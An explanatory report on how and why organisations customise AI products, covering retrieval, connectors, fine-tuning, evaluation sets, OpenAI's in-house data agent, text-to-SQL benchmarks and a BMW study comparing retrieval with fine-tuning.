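# Why organisations customise AI products, and what customisation involves

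## Standard products and the ways to adapt them

Businesses, hospitals and public bodies can buy capable AI systems ready-made. Most of these rest on a large language model, a program that has been trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to what users type. An off-the-shelf product is an AI model or application that a supplier sells in the same form to every customer, apart from settings and typed instructions. Customisation is any change for one organisation that goes beyond those settings and instructions. It may involve the data the system can reach, the software it works with, the model itself or the tests it has to pass. Many organisations customise their AI products even though the work takes money and staff time and the standard models keep improving in the meantime.

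### What a general assistant lacks

Suppose a shop clerk asks a general assistant, "May this customer have a refund?" The assistant can explain what refund policies usually contain and draft a polite letter, but it cannot answer the question. The shop's policy (for example, thirty days and no sale items) was not in its training text, and it has no access to the order record, which shows what the customer bought and when. Even with the right answer, it would have no authority to pay the refund, and somebody at the shop would have to decide how large a refund may go out without a manager's signature.

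The shop may also have unwritten habits, such as always bending the thirty-day rule for long-standing customers. Finally, it has no test of correctness, so nobody can tell whether the assistant gets 70% of refunds right or 99% until the shop settles which of last year's decisions were right.

A more capable model would help with some of these gaps much more than with others. A capable enough model might infer the habit about old customers from a few hundred past decisions, but no model could deduce when a particular person bought a toaster.

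### The forms of adaptation

The lightest form of adaptation is prompting, or steering a model only by the instructions and examples in its input. Anyone who can write can do it, and it leaves the model and its connections unchanged, so it counts as ordinary use of an off-the-shelf product. For example, the clerk could paste the refund policy above the question. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) traces the practice to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could perform a new task when given a few worked examples in its prompt. The results depend on the wording and the order of the examples, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. *A Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (Trusov, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 50 rounds of revision are common, and that a prompt good enough for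 a quick demonstration often works poorly in daily use.

Pasting is impractical when the firm has ten thousand documents. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, finds relevant passages in an outside store when a question comes in and adds them to the model's input. Beforehand, software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the software computes an embedding for the question and picks the passages with the most similar ones. Keyword search can also find passages, and some systems combine the two methods. Memory works in much the same way, except that the store holds notes from earlier sessions with a user.

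Retrieval changes what the model reads without changing the model. A firm's own programmers or a supplier can set it up, but someone inside the firm has to say which documents are current and who may see them. Guruprakash and Krithika call it the default for companies whose questions concern documents the supplier never trained on. They also point out that if the search brings up the wrong passage, the model will quote it accurately. A shop that keeps last year's refund policy in the same folder as this year's will therefore get confident answers from both.

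The order record is in a database, so the model needs a connector, which is software that lets a model read from or act in another system. A model that carries out a task over several steps, by calling such tools and reading the results, is an agent. With the right connectors, an agent could look up the order and, if the shop permits it, issue the refund. Connectors change what information the system can access and what actions it can take, again without changing the model. Adding them requires engineers who understand the database and a manager who can grant the permission. This is usually part of workflow integration, which means fitting an AI system into the software, permissions, approvals and hand-overs of an existing job.

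Other methods change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Trusov and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 80,000 pairs of inputs and good outputs, and consider the quality of the pairs more important than their number. Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many practitioners use low-rank adaptation. This method freezes a block of weights, trains two smaller blocks, and adds their product to the original. If the original block has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two smaller blocks of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 contain only 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer. Guruprakash and Krithika report that reductions of two to three orders of magnitude are normal, with a small loss in quality.

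Continued training is a much bigger undertaking, in which a model trains further on a very large body of an organisation's own text or code, at or near the end of its original training. Anyone with the hardware can retrain an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. Customers can retrain a closed model only in the ways its supplier offers. Both kinds of training risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities as it trains further on narrow data.

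Neither kind of fine-tuning connects the model to outside data. Fine-tuning on old replies could give the shop's assistant the right tone, and perhaps the right degree of leniency, but it would not supply the date this customer bought the toaster. If the policy changes on Monday, the model's weights will still reflect last week's policy. Trusov and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, fine-tuning to change the style of the answers and retrieval where facts matter or change often. The rule is rough, because a model trained on enough of a firm's text will also pick up facts.

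The last form of adaptation adds tests and approvals without changing the model, and it involves the organisation most deeply. An evaluation set is a collection of questions or tasks with known good answers, which people use to test a system before and after each change. The shop might take 200 old refund requests, have its most experienced clerks agree on the right decision for each, and run every new version of the assistant against them. A supplier can write the testing software, but only the shop can decide which refunds were right. Free-form answers are harder to mark. Automatic scores can measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, but where no such text exists, Trusov and colleagues note that human judgement becomes crucial, either from a panel of experts or from the users themselves. The shop might also require a manager to approve any refund above £100.

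### Sticky information

Suppliers often do not do all the adapting, even though they know the technology far better than the shop does and specialists tend to get better with practice. Eric von Hippel (1994) explained why in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. Solving a problem requires bringing the relevant information and the problem-solving skill together in one place, and some information is expensive to move. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to transfer it to a given place in a form that a given person there can use. The definition is deliberately broad, covering the price an owner charges and the ignorance of the person asking as well as the nature of the information.

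Some knowledge is sticky because the people who have it cannot state it. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never fully emptying their lungs, but few of them could explain this. Other knowledge is sticky because there is so much of it and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that successfully copying a gravity-wave detector might depend on how the builder glued one component and on the journal his technician always laid on top as a weight. Transferring knowledge can be expensive even between willing partners. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study of 26 international technology transfers, in which transferring the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of total project costs, averaging 19%.

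Von Hippel derived several predictions from this, including that problem-solving will tend to move to wherever the sticky information is, and that it will move back and forth if both sides hold some. He and a colleague followed 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards, and found that the diagnosis moved between the factory and the development laboratory about twice per problem on average, and in some cases seven times. An AI supplier may reduce this back-and-forth by sending a forward-deployed engineer, who works inside the customer's organisation to build and adapt the product.

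The remaining option is to spend money on making information less sticky, and the supplier has more reason to do this than any one customer. If a supplier serves *n* customers, its technical knowledge is used *n* times, while each customer's local knowledge is used once. If both are equally sticky, the total gain from making the supplier's knowledge portable is *n* times the gain from doing the same for one customer's. The supplier therefore puts its expertise into a toolkit, and each customer does the part that needs local knowledge.

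*Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) describes the customisation of business telephone systems that linked customers' calls to a firm's computer records, for example at mail-order firms and stockbrokers. These systems had to fit each firm's business practices, which were typically non-standard. At first, specialists visited the firm, studied how it worked and drew a diagram for programmers. During the 1990s, suppliers began to sell toolkits of ready-made blocks, with names such as "get data about this caller", which people without programming skills could arrange on a screen. Simple systems then needed no specialist, but complex ones still needed one at the design stage.

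The case fits the theory well, but von Hippel concedes that his data cannot rule out other explanations. He also picked the industry because it made customised products, so the case offers evidence about who adapts products that need it, but little evidence about how often products need adapting.

### Co-invention

Even if the shop could effortlessly pass all its knowledge to the supplier, it would still have to decide what the refund clerk does once the assistant handles the easy cases. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) calls this work co-invention, meaning the experiments and discoveries by which users make a general technology valuable in their own business. It includes finding a use for the system's output, and then changing jobs, reporting lines and procedures to suit.

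One study examined the move from mainframes, where one central computer did nearly everything, to client/server systems, which split the work between desktop computers and smaller shared machines. It used annual surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that used mainframes in 1989, close to 60% of all such users, until 1994. The most complicated sites switched last, although the trade press had expected them to switch first because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes and had the most to gain. Sites that mainly ran scientific calculations moved early, while banks, insurers and state and local governments moved late.

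At sites with complex applications, a rise of about 25 percentage points in the share of software written in-house delayed the first step away from mainframes by 10 to 15%. The delay was under 3% at sites with simple applications, and could have been chance. In-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe, which suggests that the hard part was working out how to begin.

Bresnahan and Greenstein could not observe the cost of co-invention directly, so they inferred it from the kinds of software at each site. Their result therefore depends on accepting that, for example, a large share of networking software indicates a complicated organisation. But the pattern across industries also supports it, and the rival explanations fit the evidence less well. Dependence on the old vendor slowed the start of a switch more than its completion, and there was little evidence that computer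 departments obstructed switching.

Their figures are also a reason not to assume that every organisation needs something special. Each site listed its most important programs, typically about thirty. A third of the sites listed no programs written by their own staff, and at half of all the sites such programs made up less than a tenth of the list.

An organisation can also change itself to fit the product. *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* (Davenport, 1998) examined the large packages that run a company's accounts, orders, stock and payroll from a single database. The best known, SAP's R/3, had more than 3,000 configuration tables, in which a buyer chose settings such as how to value its inventory. Dell spent more than a year going through them. A buyer whose practice was not among the options could change the practice, rewrite some of the package's code, or keep an old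 system and build a link to it. The last two options took time and money and gave up some of the benefit of a single database.

Most buyers adjusted their procedures instead. One company used to send its most important customers goods already set aside for someone else, but its new system was not flexible enough to allow this. The practice resembled the shop's leniency towards old customers, and the case shows that the buyer's habit, rather than the software, may have to change. Compaq, however, wrote its own software for forecasting demand and handling orders because it expected to compete on those two functions, although this cost considerably more than the vendor's modules.

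According to Davenport, nearly every company in the personal-computer, semiconductor and petrochemical industries was installing R/3 at the time. The same package could serve all of these companies, if imperfectly, despite their differences. Market fragmentation is the degree to which buyers' differing needs prevent a few standard products from serving most of them. By that measure, this market was less fragmented than the variety of its customers would suggest.

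### The view that customisation is temporary

On one view, a capable enough model could learn a job as a new employee does, from ordinary documents and instructions. A new shop clerk who does not know the refund policy gets a manual, a login and some advice, and after a few weeks handles refunds alone. If models could learn this way, most customisation would be a stopgap for weaknesses that later models will not have.

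Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, set out a strong version of this in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, published in One Useful Thing in July 2025. The "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that AI researchers kept building human expertise into their programs and kept losing to general methods with more computing power. In chess, the standard example, programmers spent decades encoding what masters know about openings and endgames, and in 2017 AlphaZero surpassed all of it by playing against itself. If offices are like chess, a company does not need to map its tangled procedures before it brings in AI. It can define what a good sales report looks like, for example, and let the system work out how to produce one.

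In a small test of his own, Mollick gave two agents the same single request for a chart. The first ran on hundreds of lines of hand-written instructions, and OpenAI had trained the second on the quality of its results. The second found more credible sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while the first agent's spreadsheet had errors. Mollick thought the second would probably improve faster, but he did not claim to know which was better overall. By March 2026 he sounded more confident. *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), a summary by the investment firm Insight Partners of a conversation with him, describes the bitter lesson as already reaching businesses.

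Older history gives the view some support. Prompting with a few examples replaced fine-tuning for some tasks. Von Hippel reports that in the telephone industry, adding fax functions was work for sophisticated development firms in the late 1980s, but by 1992 or 1993 it was a standard block in toolkits for ordinary users. Bresnahan and Greenstein saw difficult switches become rarer over the five years they studied, and thought that some co-invention costs might keep falling.

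One objection is that official documents leave out much of how an organisation works. One Useful Thing describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of employees who mapped how their company really worked. They found whole processes whose output nobody used, and semi-official routes for getting things done. When the chief executive saw the map, he put his head on the table. A model that read only the official documents would get a false picture of how such a company works. One reply is that unwritten rules leave traces, so a good model could infer a shop's leniency towards old customers from its refund records. But the model would need access to those records, and the organisation would need some assurance that the past decisions were good ones.

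The comparison with a new employee supports the opposing view least on access and authority, because someone has to create a login and set a spending limit for a new employee too, however capable they are. Under Mollick's argument, the organisation also still has to define good output. But this work need not be repeated for each customer. If thousands of shops run the same order software, a supplier can write one connector and sell it to all of them, which makes it part of an off-the-shelf product.

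So the retrained weights could turn out to be "temporary" while the approvals are not, or both could be temporary for different reasons. The useful cases are those where a customised system and a later general model face the same task, and what the general model had to be given before it caught up matters a good deal.

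## OpenAI's own data agent: retrieval over company data

OpenAI's business is making general models, but it also built a custom AI system for its own staff, which it does not sell. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about company data in plain English. It runs on GPT-5.2, a general model that OpenAI also offered to outside developers. Emma Tang, who heads data infrastructure at OpenAI, told the technology news site VentureBeat that her team had not fine-tuned the model. OpenAI instead customised what the model can read, and the permissions and tests around it.

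### The problem of 70,000 datasets

In January 2026 OpenAI's data platform held more than 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) in 70,000 datasets, and over 3,500 employees used it. To get a figure from it, someone has to know which tables to query and then write the query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Many of the tables look alike. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how they differed, since only some included logged-out users.

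The same metric can also have several definitions. Tang gave the example of two dashboards that showed different growth in ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The agent traced the discrepancy to five factors in a few minutes. She said this would have taken a person hours or even days.

An analyst who has the right tables can still combine them wrongly. Suppose one table lists users and another lists their devices, with one row per device. A query that joins the two tables and counts the rows will count anyone with a phone and a laptop twice. The database reports no error, because the query is valid SQL.

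### One question, step by step

One question in the post is how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator on each of the last 30 days. Xu and colleagues do not show the query used to answer it, but their description of the system makes the steps fairly clear.

Before anyone asks a question, a daily job collects information about the tables from records of how people have used them, experts' written descriptions, and the code that produces them. The job merges this information into descriptions in a standard format, computes embeddings for them and stores the results.

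When the question comes in, the software compares its embedding with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. If each list of numbers is scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), that of a table of image requests is (0.6, 0.8) and that of a table of invoices is (0.96, −0.28). The image table scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the invoice table scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60. The system adds the image table's description to the model's input and leaves out the invoice table's. It can also search for exact text, which suits names and codes.

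Tang called finding the right table the agent's biggest problem. Embeddings can easily separate tables about images from tables about invoices, but they are worse at separating two image tables that differ only in whether they include logged-out users, because the descriptions are nearly the same. The model has to read the descriptions to choose between them. It tended to be overconfident, settling on a table and starting the analysis at once. Tang's team changed the prompt so that the agent compares more candidates first, and the results improved.

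Next, the model writes the SQL. Here the query would keep the rows from the last 30 days, discard logged-out users and count the distinct users on each day. Someone who makes three images on Monday and one on Tuesday should count once on each day. Counting images would give four for this person, and counting distinct users over the whole month would give one. Any of these figures could reasonably be called "usage", so the model needs the company's definition. If a question is vague, the agent prompts the user to clarify it, and if nobody replies, it uses a default such as the last seven or 30 days.

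The agent then runs the query and examines the result. If there are no rows, a join or filter is probably wrong, so the agent investigates, changes the query and tries again. But a wrong answer that looks plausible doesn't trigger this check. If the query had included logged-out users, for example, the figure would just be too high. The agent lists its assumptions with each answer and links to the underlying results so employees can check them, but spotting this kind of mistake takes some knowledge of the data.

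### Six layers of context

Xu and colleagues divide the agent's information into six layers. The most basic is table usage, which covers column names and types, which tables feed into which, and past queries. Without it, the model would have to guess which tables belong together. Most past queries make poor examples because people constantly run trivial ones to see the first ten rows of a table. The team therefore marks established dashboards and executive reports as sources of truth and gives everything else less weight.

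Human annotations are descriptions of tables and columns written by employees who know the subject. They explain what the data mean to the business and note known caveats. A column called "active" might mean that someone opened the app or that they sent a message, and a model given only the name would have to guess which.

For the layer called Codex enrichment, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the code that produces the important tables. It records what each row represents, how fresh the data are, which columns can join the table to others, and which tables are similar. Two tables can have nearly the same columns even though one covers only traffic from ChatGPT itself. The difference may be visible only in the code, so a model that can't read the code could easily choose the wrong table. Codex repeats this work daily, so nobody has to update the notes by hand.

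The agent gets institutional knowledge from Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, which record launches, outages, codenames and the official definitions of metrics. When an employee asked why connector use had dipped in December, the agent replied that a logging fault had been causing an undercount since 13 November 2025. It might have reported a real fall in demand if it had seen only the usage figures.

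The agent's memory stores corrections that are hard to work out from other sources. For example, the agent could not pick out the data for one experiment because the filter depended on an exact string in the experiment's settings. Without saving that string, it would have searched for something similar and might have included the wrong people.

Finally, runtime context is the information the agent gets by querying the data warehouse, the company's central data store, while it works on a question. The agent needs this when a table's description is missing or out of date. Otherwise it might query a column that no longer exists.

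Tang's team found in tests that a small amount of accurate, carefully chosen material gave better results than a large amount of unselected material. The model had trouble with tools whose functions overlapped, so the team merged or removed some of them. Detailed instructions on how to carry out an analysis also made the results worse, so the team replaced them with more general guidance. This fits Mollick's argument that people should define the goal and leave the method to the model. But the team still had to provide facts about its tables that no outside supplier had.

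### Saved corrections and permissions

When a user corrects the agent, or the agent finds something unexpected in the data, it offers to save the lesson as a note for that user or for the whole company. Users can also write and edit notes by hand. A shared note can spread a mistake, too. The team also noticed that employees kept running the same analyses, so it packaged some of them, such as weekly business reports, as reusable instructions that give every user consistent results.

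Xu and colleagues use the image-generator question to illustrate the benefit of memory. One screenshot shows the agent without memory still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. Another shows that with memory it had worked for 1 minute and 22 seconds, because the saved notes led it to the right tables. The comparison covers only one question, and the screenshots do not show whether the answer was correct. The post gives no accuracy rate for the agent.

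OpenAI calls the agent's access "pass-through". The agent uses the employee's credentials, so it can query only the tables that the employee can already read. If the employee doesn't have access to a table, the agent reports this or uses another table that the employee can read. Two colleagues could therefore get different answers to the same question, which is another reason to list the assumptions.

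Documents need the same protection. OpenAI stores them with their permissions, and the retrieval service checks these during each search. Without that check, a well-phrased question could bring up a confidential salary file for anyone in the company. The agent also stays out of public channels, where its answer might reach people who lack the asker's permissions.

Tang called these guardrails deliberately "dumb" because they do not depend on the model's judgement. The agent can write only to a temporary area that the team wipes periodically, so OpenAI has mostly avoided the harder question of which live records an agent may change.

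### The evaluation set

OpenAI also had to decide what counts as a correct answer. Its staff chose questions about important metrics and common kinds of analysis, and wrote a "golden" SQL query by hand for each one. In a test, the agent receives the question and writes its own query. Software then runs that query and compares its output with the golden query's.

An automatic grader compares both the SQL and the resulting data, and gives a score with an explanation. Comparing only the text of the queries would not work, because quite different queries can return the same figures. The results can also differ harmlessly, for example when one has an extra column. The team runs the tests continuously during development and uses them to catch problems in the live system, since a change that improves one kind of answer can make another worse.

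Writing the golden queries forces people to settle definitions. For the image generator, someone has to decide whether a failed request counts as use, and whether a day ends at midnight in California or in London. Because the set covers only metrics the staff thought to include, a good score is weaker evidence of how well the agent will handle the unusual questions employees ask later.

### What the agent took to build

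Two engineers built the agent in three months, and AI wrote about 70% of the code, according to VentureBeat. The team estimates that the agent saves two to four hours of work per query, but neither the post nor the interview explains how the team made this estimate.

The headcount leaves out much of the work the agent relies on. Experts had written descriptions of the tables, and analysts had built the dashboards the agent treats as authoritative. The team also introduced the agent one department at a time, and prepared memory and context for each. Tang advised other companies that their data must be clean and annotated enough, with a source of truth the agent can find.

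OpenAI built the agent with tools that it also offers to outside developers, so other companies could copy the design, though not the contents of the six layers.

### Tests on realistic databases

OpenAI gives no accuracy rate, so the best evidence on how well models query company databases comes from public tests. The older ones were fairly easy. In Spider 1.0, from 2018, databases have 27 columns on average, and a method based on GPT-4 answered 91.2% of the questions correctly. According to *GROUND* (2026), Spider 1.0 and a similar test called BIRD also did not separately test the use of approved metrics, required filters or limits on who may see which rows.

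*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a test closer to real work, with 632 tasks on databases that average more than 740 columns. The correct queries are about eight times as long as in Spider 1.0. For most tasks, software runs the system's query and checks whether the essential parts of the result match a reference answer. The best system in 2024, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the tasks. In a sample of 300 examples, choosing the wrong tables or columns accounted for 27.6% of the errors, and faulty analysis for 35.5%.

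That gap has since nearly closed, at least for specialised systems. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions that all run on the Snowflake data platform, o1-preview scored 23.8%. The top score in the ranking on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website has since reached 90.3%. The software around the model made a large difference. In the ranking, Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.8% with a basic agent and 61.4% with one from the Chinese company Meituan.

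Newer models may need less of this software. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the Snowflake questions to be more explicit and to require the platform's built-in AI functions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3% with a minimal set of tools. Three agent frameworks that were more elaborate did no better than the minimal setup when they used the same model.

The Spider 2.0-Snow scores need some care because many of the reference answers were wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and co-authors, 2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 questions whose reference queries were public. In one, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude. The paper checked the August 2025 version, and the maintainers updated the reference queries that October. Better marking probably explains only a small part of the rise in scores, since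 o1-preview with the basic agent is still at about 24% in the updated ranking. But XLANG Lab had released the expected answers in December 2024 so that teams could test themselves, which made it possible to tune a system to these questions.

Spider 2.0 also differs from a private company's data in ways that make it easier. Many of its databases come from public collections, and its queries come from tutorials, forums and open projects. For the Snowflake version, the annotators made sure each question stated its conditions clearly, whereas an employee who asks about "active users" rarely specifies what counts as active.

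*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) instead used private data warehouses, whose contents public models are unlikely to have seen in training. One holds records of a university's buildings and rooms. The first version had only 93 questions. GPT-4o answered none of them correctly when a search step had to find the tables, and 2% when it was given exactly the right ones. In the search step, three embedding models found every necessary table among their top ten results for only 18% to 21% of the questions, compared with at least 97% on Spider 1.0.

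The current version has 9,128 questions on 812 tables, and Chen and colleagues keep 1,150 of them private so that nobody can tune a system to them. Some questions come from real query logs, and others are synthetic and checked by experts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the best published result, 11.4%. GPT-5.2, the model behind OpenAI's data agent, reached 10.8%. Both used an agent framework called ReFoRCE, which has scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0.

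OpenAI's layers could prevent some of the failures. In one question about virtual classes, the model filtered for "Virtual", but the database also used "online", "webinar" and "remote". Another question required knowing that tables labelled "IAP" concern the university's independent activities period.

But missing local knowledge is only part of the difficulty. Averaged across models, ReFoRCE answered 32.0% of the questions that needed local knowledge but were otherwise simple, and only 7.2% of the complicated questions that needed no local knowledge. When Chen and colleagues gave the systems the right tables, joins, columns and filters, along with a breakdown of each question into steps, accuracy rose to just 30.1%. Nearly half of the remaining errors were in the analysis itself, such as grouping rows at the wrong level. A more capable model could well avoid many of these errors without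 customisation.

It is unclear how far the newest models have closed the gap. *NIFT-SQL* (2026), which dates from November, still gives 10.8% as the state of the art on BEAVER, although OpenAI was already using GPT-5.2 in January. In published results, the gap has nearly closed on Spider 2.0-Snow and remains very wide on BEAVER, but the BEAVER results predate the current models.

In *Beyond the Harness*, Gwimm and Eisenach (2026) tested whether the kind of context OpenAI collects improves a model's answers. They had a model write reference notes about a major online retailer's tables, based on past queries. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 34 of 102 test questions right, up from 26. Improving the prompts and search tools instead raised the number to 28. The sample is small, and the result did not clearly carry over to BEAVER, another set of test questions, which has no comparable record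 of everyday use. There, their best system scored 9.0% on 300 questions, against 6.3% for the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes software that learns how tables fit together from logs of past queries. On BEAVER, 95.7% of its queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for ordinary retrieval. The software is better at finding columns that exist, but a query that runs can still return the wrong figure.

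The largest gain came from a system designed around one company's database. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026) created 900 questions about the records of tickets and other work at DevRev, a software firm that employs some of the team. Their system answered 91.7% correctly, compared with about 37% for the best alternative. Like OpenAI's agent, it uses an existing model without fine-tuning. It browses a catalogue of tables, looks up more of them when a query fails, and saves rules learned from its errors. But the DevRev data come with unusually full descriptions of each field, and the same team designed the system and the test, so other companies may not see the same advantage.

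## BMW's test of retrieval against fine-tuning

OpenAI and DevRev both built their agents on models they had not fine-tuned, so neither case shows whether fine-tuning would have worked better. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval and fine-tuning on the carmaker BMW's documents. The team, from BMW and two Munich universities, tested each model in four versions: plain, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both. Retrieval consistently gave more accurate answers than fine-tuning. It also cost less overall when the researchers included the cost of users' time.

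### Manuals and quality tickets

One dataset came from car user manuals, which the team split into 2,168 sections averaging 107 tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) The other contained 3,456 tickets from BMW's quality management, averaging 393 tokens. Each ticket includes a first report of a fault and a later, fuller description.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote questions and reference answers from these texts. It also scored its ticket questions from zero to four, and the researchers kept only those that scored four. The manuals yielded 13,936 training pairs and 1,417 test questions, and the tickets yielded 10,704 training pairs and 2,294 test questions.

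The tickets were much harder for the models than the manuals. Manuals are written for drivers in ordinary language, and any customer can get one, so the models may have seen parts of them in training. The tickets are confidential notes that experts write to each other in a hurry, full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. GPT-4o marked 16% of the words in the tickets as unusual, but only 1% in the manuals. A model can often work out what a dashboard warning means from general knowledge of cars, but not what a factory's internal error code means.

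The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. In the retrieval versions, the software added the ten best-matching passages to the OpenAI models' input and the best five to the Llama models' input.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned the OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service. For the Llama models they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is the frozen block of weights, with d rows and k columns, and B and A are the two smaller blocks, LoRA replaces W with

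W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. A reduces an input of k numbers to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers, which the model adds to the output of W. The rank, r, therefore limits how complex the change can be.

The number of trained values is r × (d + k). BMW's team used a rank (r) of 64, so a block of 4,096 by 4,096 has 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 trained values instead of about 16.8 million.

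The training was cheap. Sturm and colleagues put it at $11.86 for the larger Llama model and $2.96 for the smaller one. Training GPT-4o on the manual questions would cost about $13 at the Azure prices they list. Hosting the fine-tuned model costs another $1.70 an hour, or about $286 for the seven days they assume a system runs before its next update.

### What each method changed

Sturm and colleagues found that retrieval clearly improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the manuals, but found no statistically significant difference between the fine-tuned version and the plain one. Fine-tuning did change the form of the answers, cutting their average length from 166 tokens to 26, much closer to the 15 tokens of the reference answers.

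Fine-tuning did more for the smallest model. On the manuals, it brought the 3-billion-weight Llama to about the level of plain GPT-4o. Retrieval was still better, and it also reduced the advantage of the expensive models. The larger Llama with retrieval did about as well as GPT-4o with both retrieval and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that Llama as well made no detectable difference.

On the tickets, plain GPT-4o was not detectably better than GPT-4o-mini, although it was clearly better on the manuals. This makes sense if neither model had the facts needed for the tickets, since the stronger model would then have little relevant information to use.

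### The cost of an acceptable answer

To compare costs, the team extended cost-of-pass, a measure Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025. It estimates the average amount an organisation pays for one acceptable answer.

Each attempt costs G to run the system and V for a person to check the result. The answer is acceptable with probability S. If it is not, the user tries again with probability R, and otherwise finds the answer by hand at a cost of H. A user who tries again is back at the start and faces the same expected cost, C. This gives

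C = G + V + (1 − S) × [R × C + (1 − R) × H]

Collecting the terms that contain C on the left gives C × [1 − R(1 − S)] = G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S), so

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

Suppose a run costs $0.01, a check costs $0.10, an answer by hand costs $1, and users retry half the time. At 80% accuracy, the expected cost is 0.21 / 0.90, or about $0.23. At 10% accuracy, it is 0.56 / 0.55, or about $1.02, which is more than the cost of answering by hand.

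An attempt costs G + V and saves H with probability S, so the system loses money whenever S is below (G + V) / H, which is 11% in this example. R does not affect this threshold, but it increases the losses because persistent users keep paying for bad answers.

Sturm and colleagues also assumed that checking an answer costs $0.10 and writing one by hand costs $1. They calculated an expected cost of $1.43 for a plain model on the tickets. They do not state the retry rate, R, but under their assumptions the cost can exceed $1 only if accuracy is below about 10%. For the cost to reach $1.43, users would also have to retry at least three-quarters of the time.

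Retrieval makes each run more expensive because it adds text to the prompt. Ten average tickets add about 3,900 tokens, or roughly one cent at the study's GPT-4o price. With the other values from the example, a gain of one or two percentage points in accuracy would cover that cost.

The labour costs are less certain. At a wage of $60 an hour, ten cents pays for six seconds of checking, and an engineer may well need longer to confirm an answer about a fault. If checking took half as long as finding the answer by hand, the system would need to be about 50% accurate to break even. The team found that higher labour costs did not change the ranking of the methods, but they could change whether any was worth using.

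The formula also treats retries as independent, but a model that gets a part number wrong will probably get it wrong again. It assumes that the user notices every wrong answer, so it leaves out the harm from acting on one.

The design of the test probably helped retrieval. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single passage in the retrieval store, so the search had to find only that passage. Employees also ask questions that need several documents, or that no document answers. GPT-4o also judged the answers, although it had written the reference answers and was one of the models being tested. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Atlassian, notes that model judges tend to be lenient and are sensitive to prompt length.

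### Teaching facts and teaching behaviour

BMW's fine-tuning used little text. The training pairs for the manuals came to about 470,000 tokens, roughly twice the length of the manuals. The pairs for the tickets came to about 490,000 tokens, a third of the length of the tickets, so the training data must have left out much of the tickets' content.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used far more training text. A larger model rewrote 265 short stories in many ways and wrote questions and answers about them, producing up to 700 million tokens, over 400 times the length of the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on this material, answered 68.2% of the test questions correctly without access to the stories, compared with 65.3% for the original model with retrieval. Across two models and three sets of documents, training beat retrieval in five of six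 comparisons, and combining the two did best in all six.

So enough training can teach a model facts, at least when the model is small. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) recommends retrieval to smaller manufacturers, partly because a fine-tuned model must be retrained whenever documents change. In the paper's case study, a testing laboratory had a retrieval tool running in less than a month, although the team had never built one.

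The experiments by Han and colleagues also help distinguish learning facts from learning behaviour. Practice questions about medical records improved the model's answers about the stories, even though the questions contained none of the stories' facts. The model had apparently learned how to recall what it knew and reason from it. The rewritten stories mainly taught it what happened in them.

Behaviour is much quicker to teach. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the format of a question-answering task in one or two passes through the training data and reached 93% on a held-out set of questions. As it then learned new facts, its score fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers removed the new facts from the training data, the score stayed stable. A firm that wants a certain style of answer may therefore do better to train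 on facts the model already knows.

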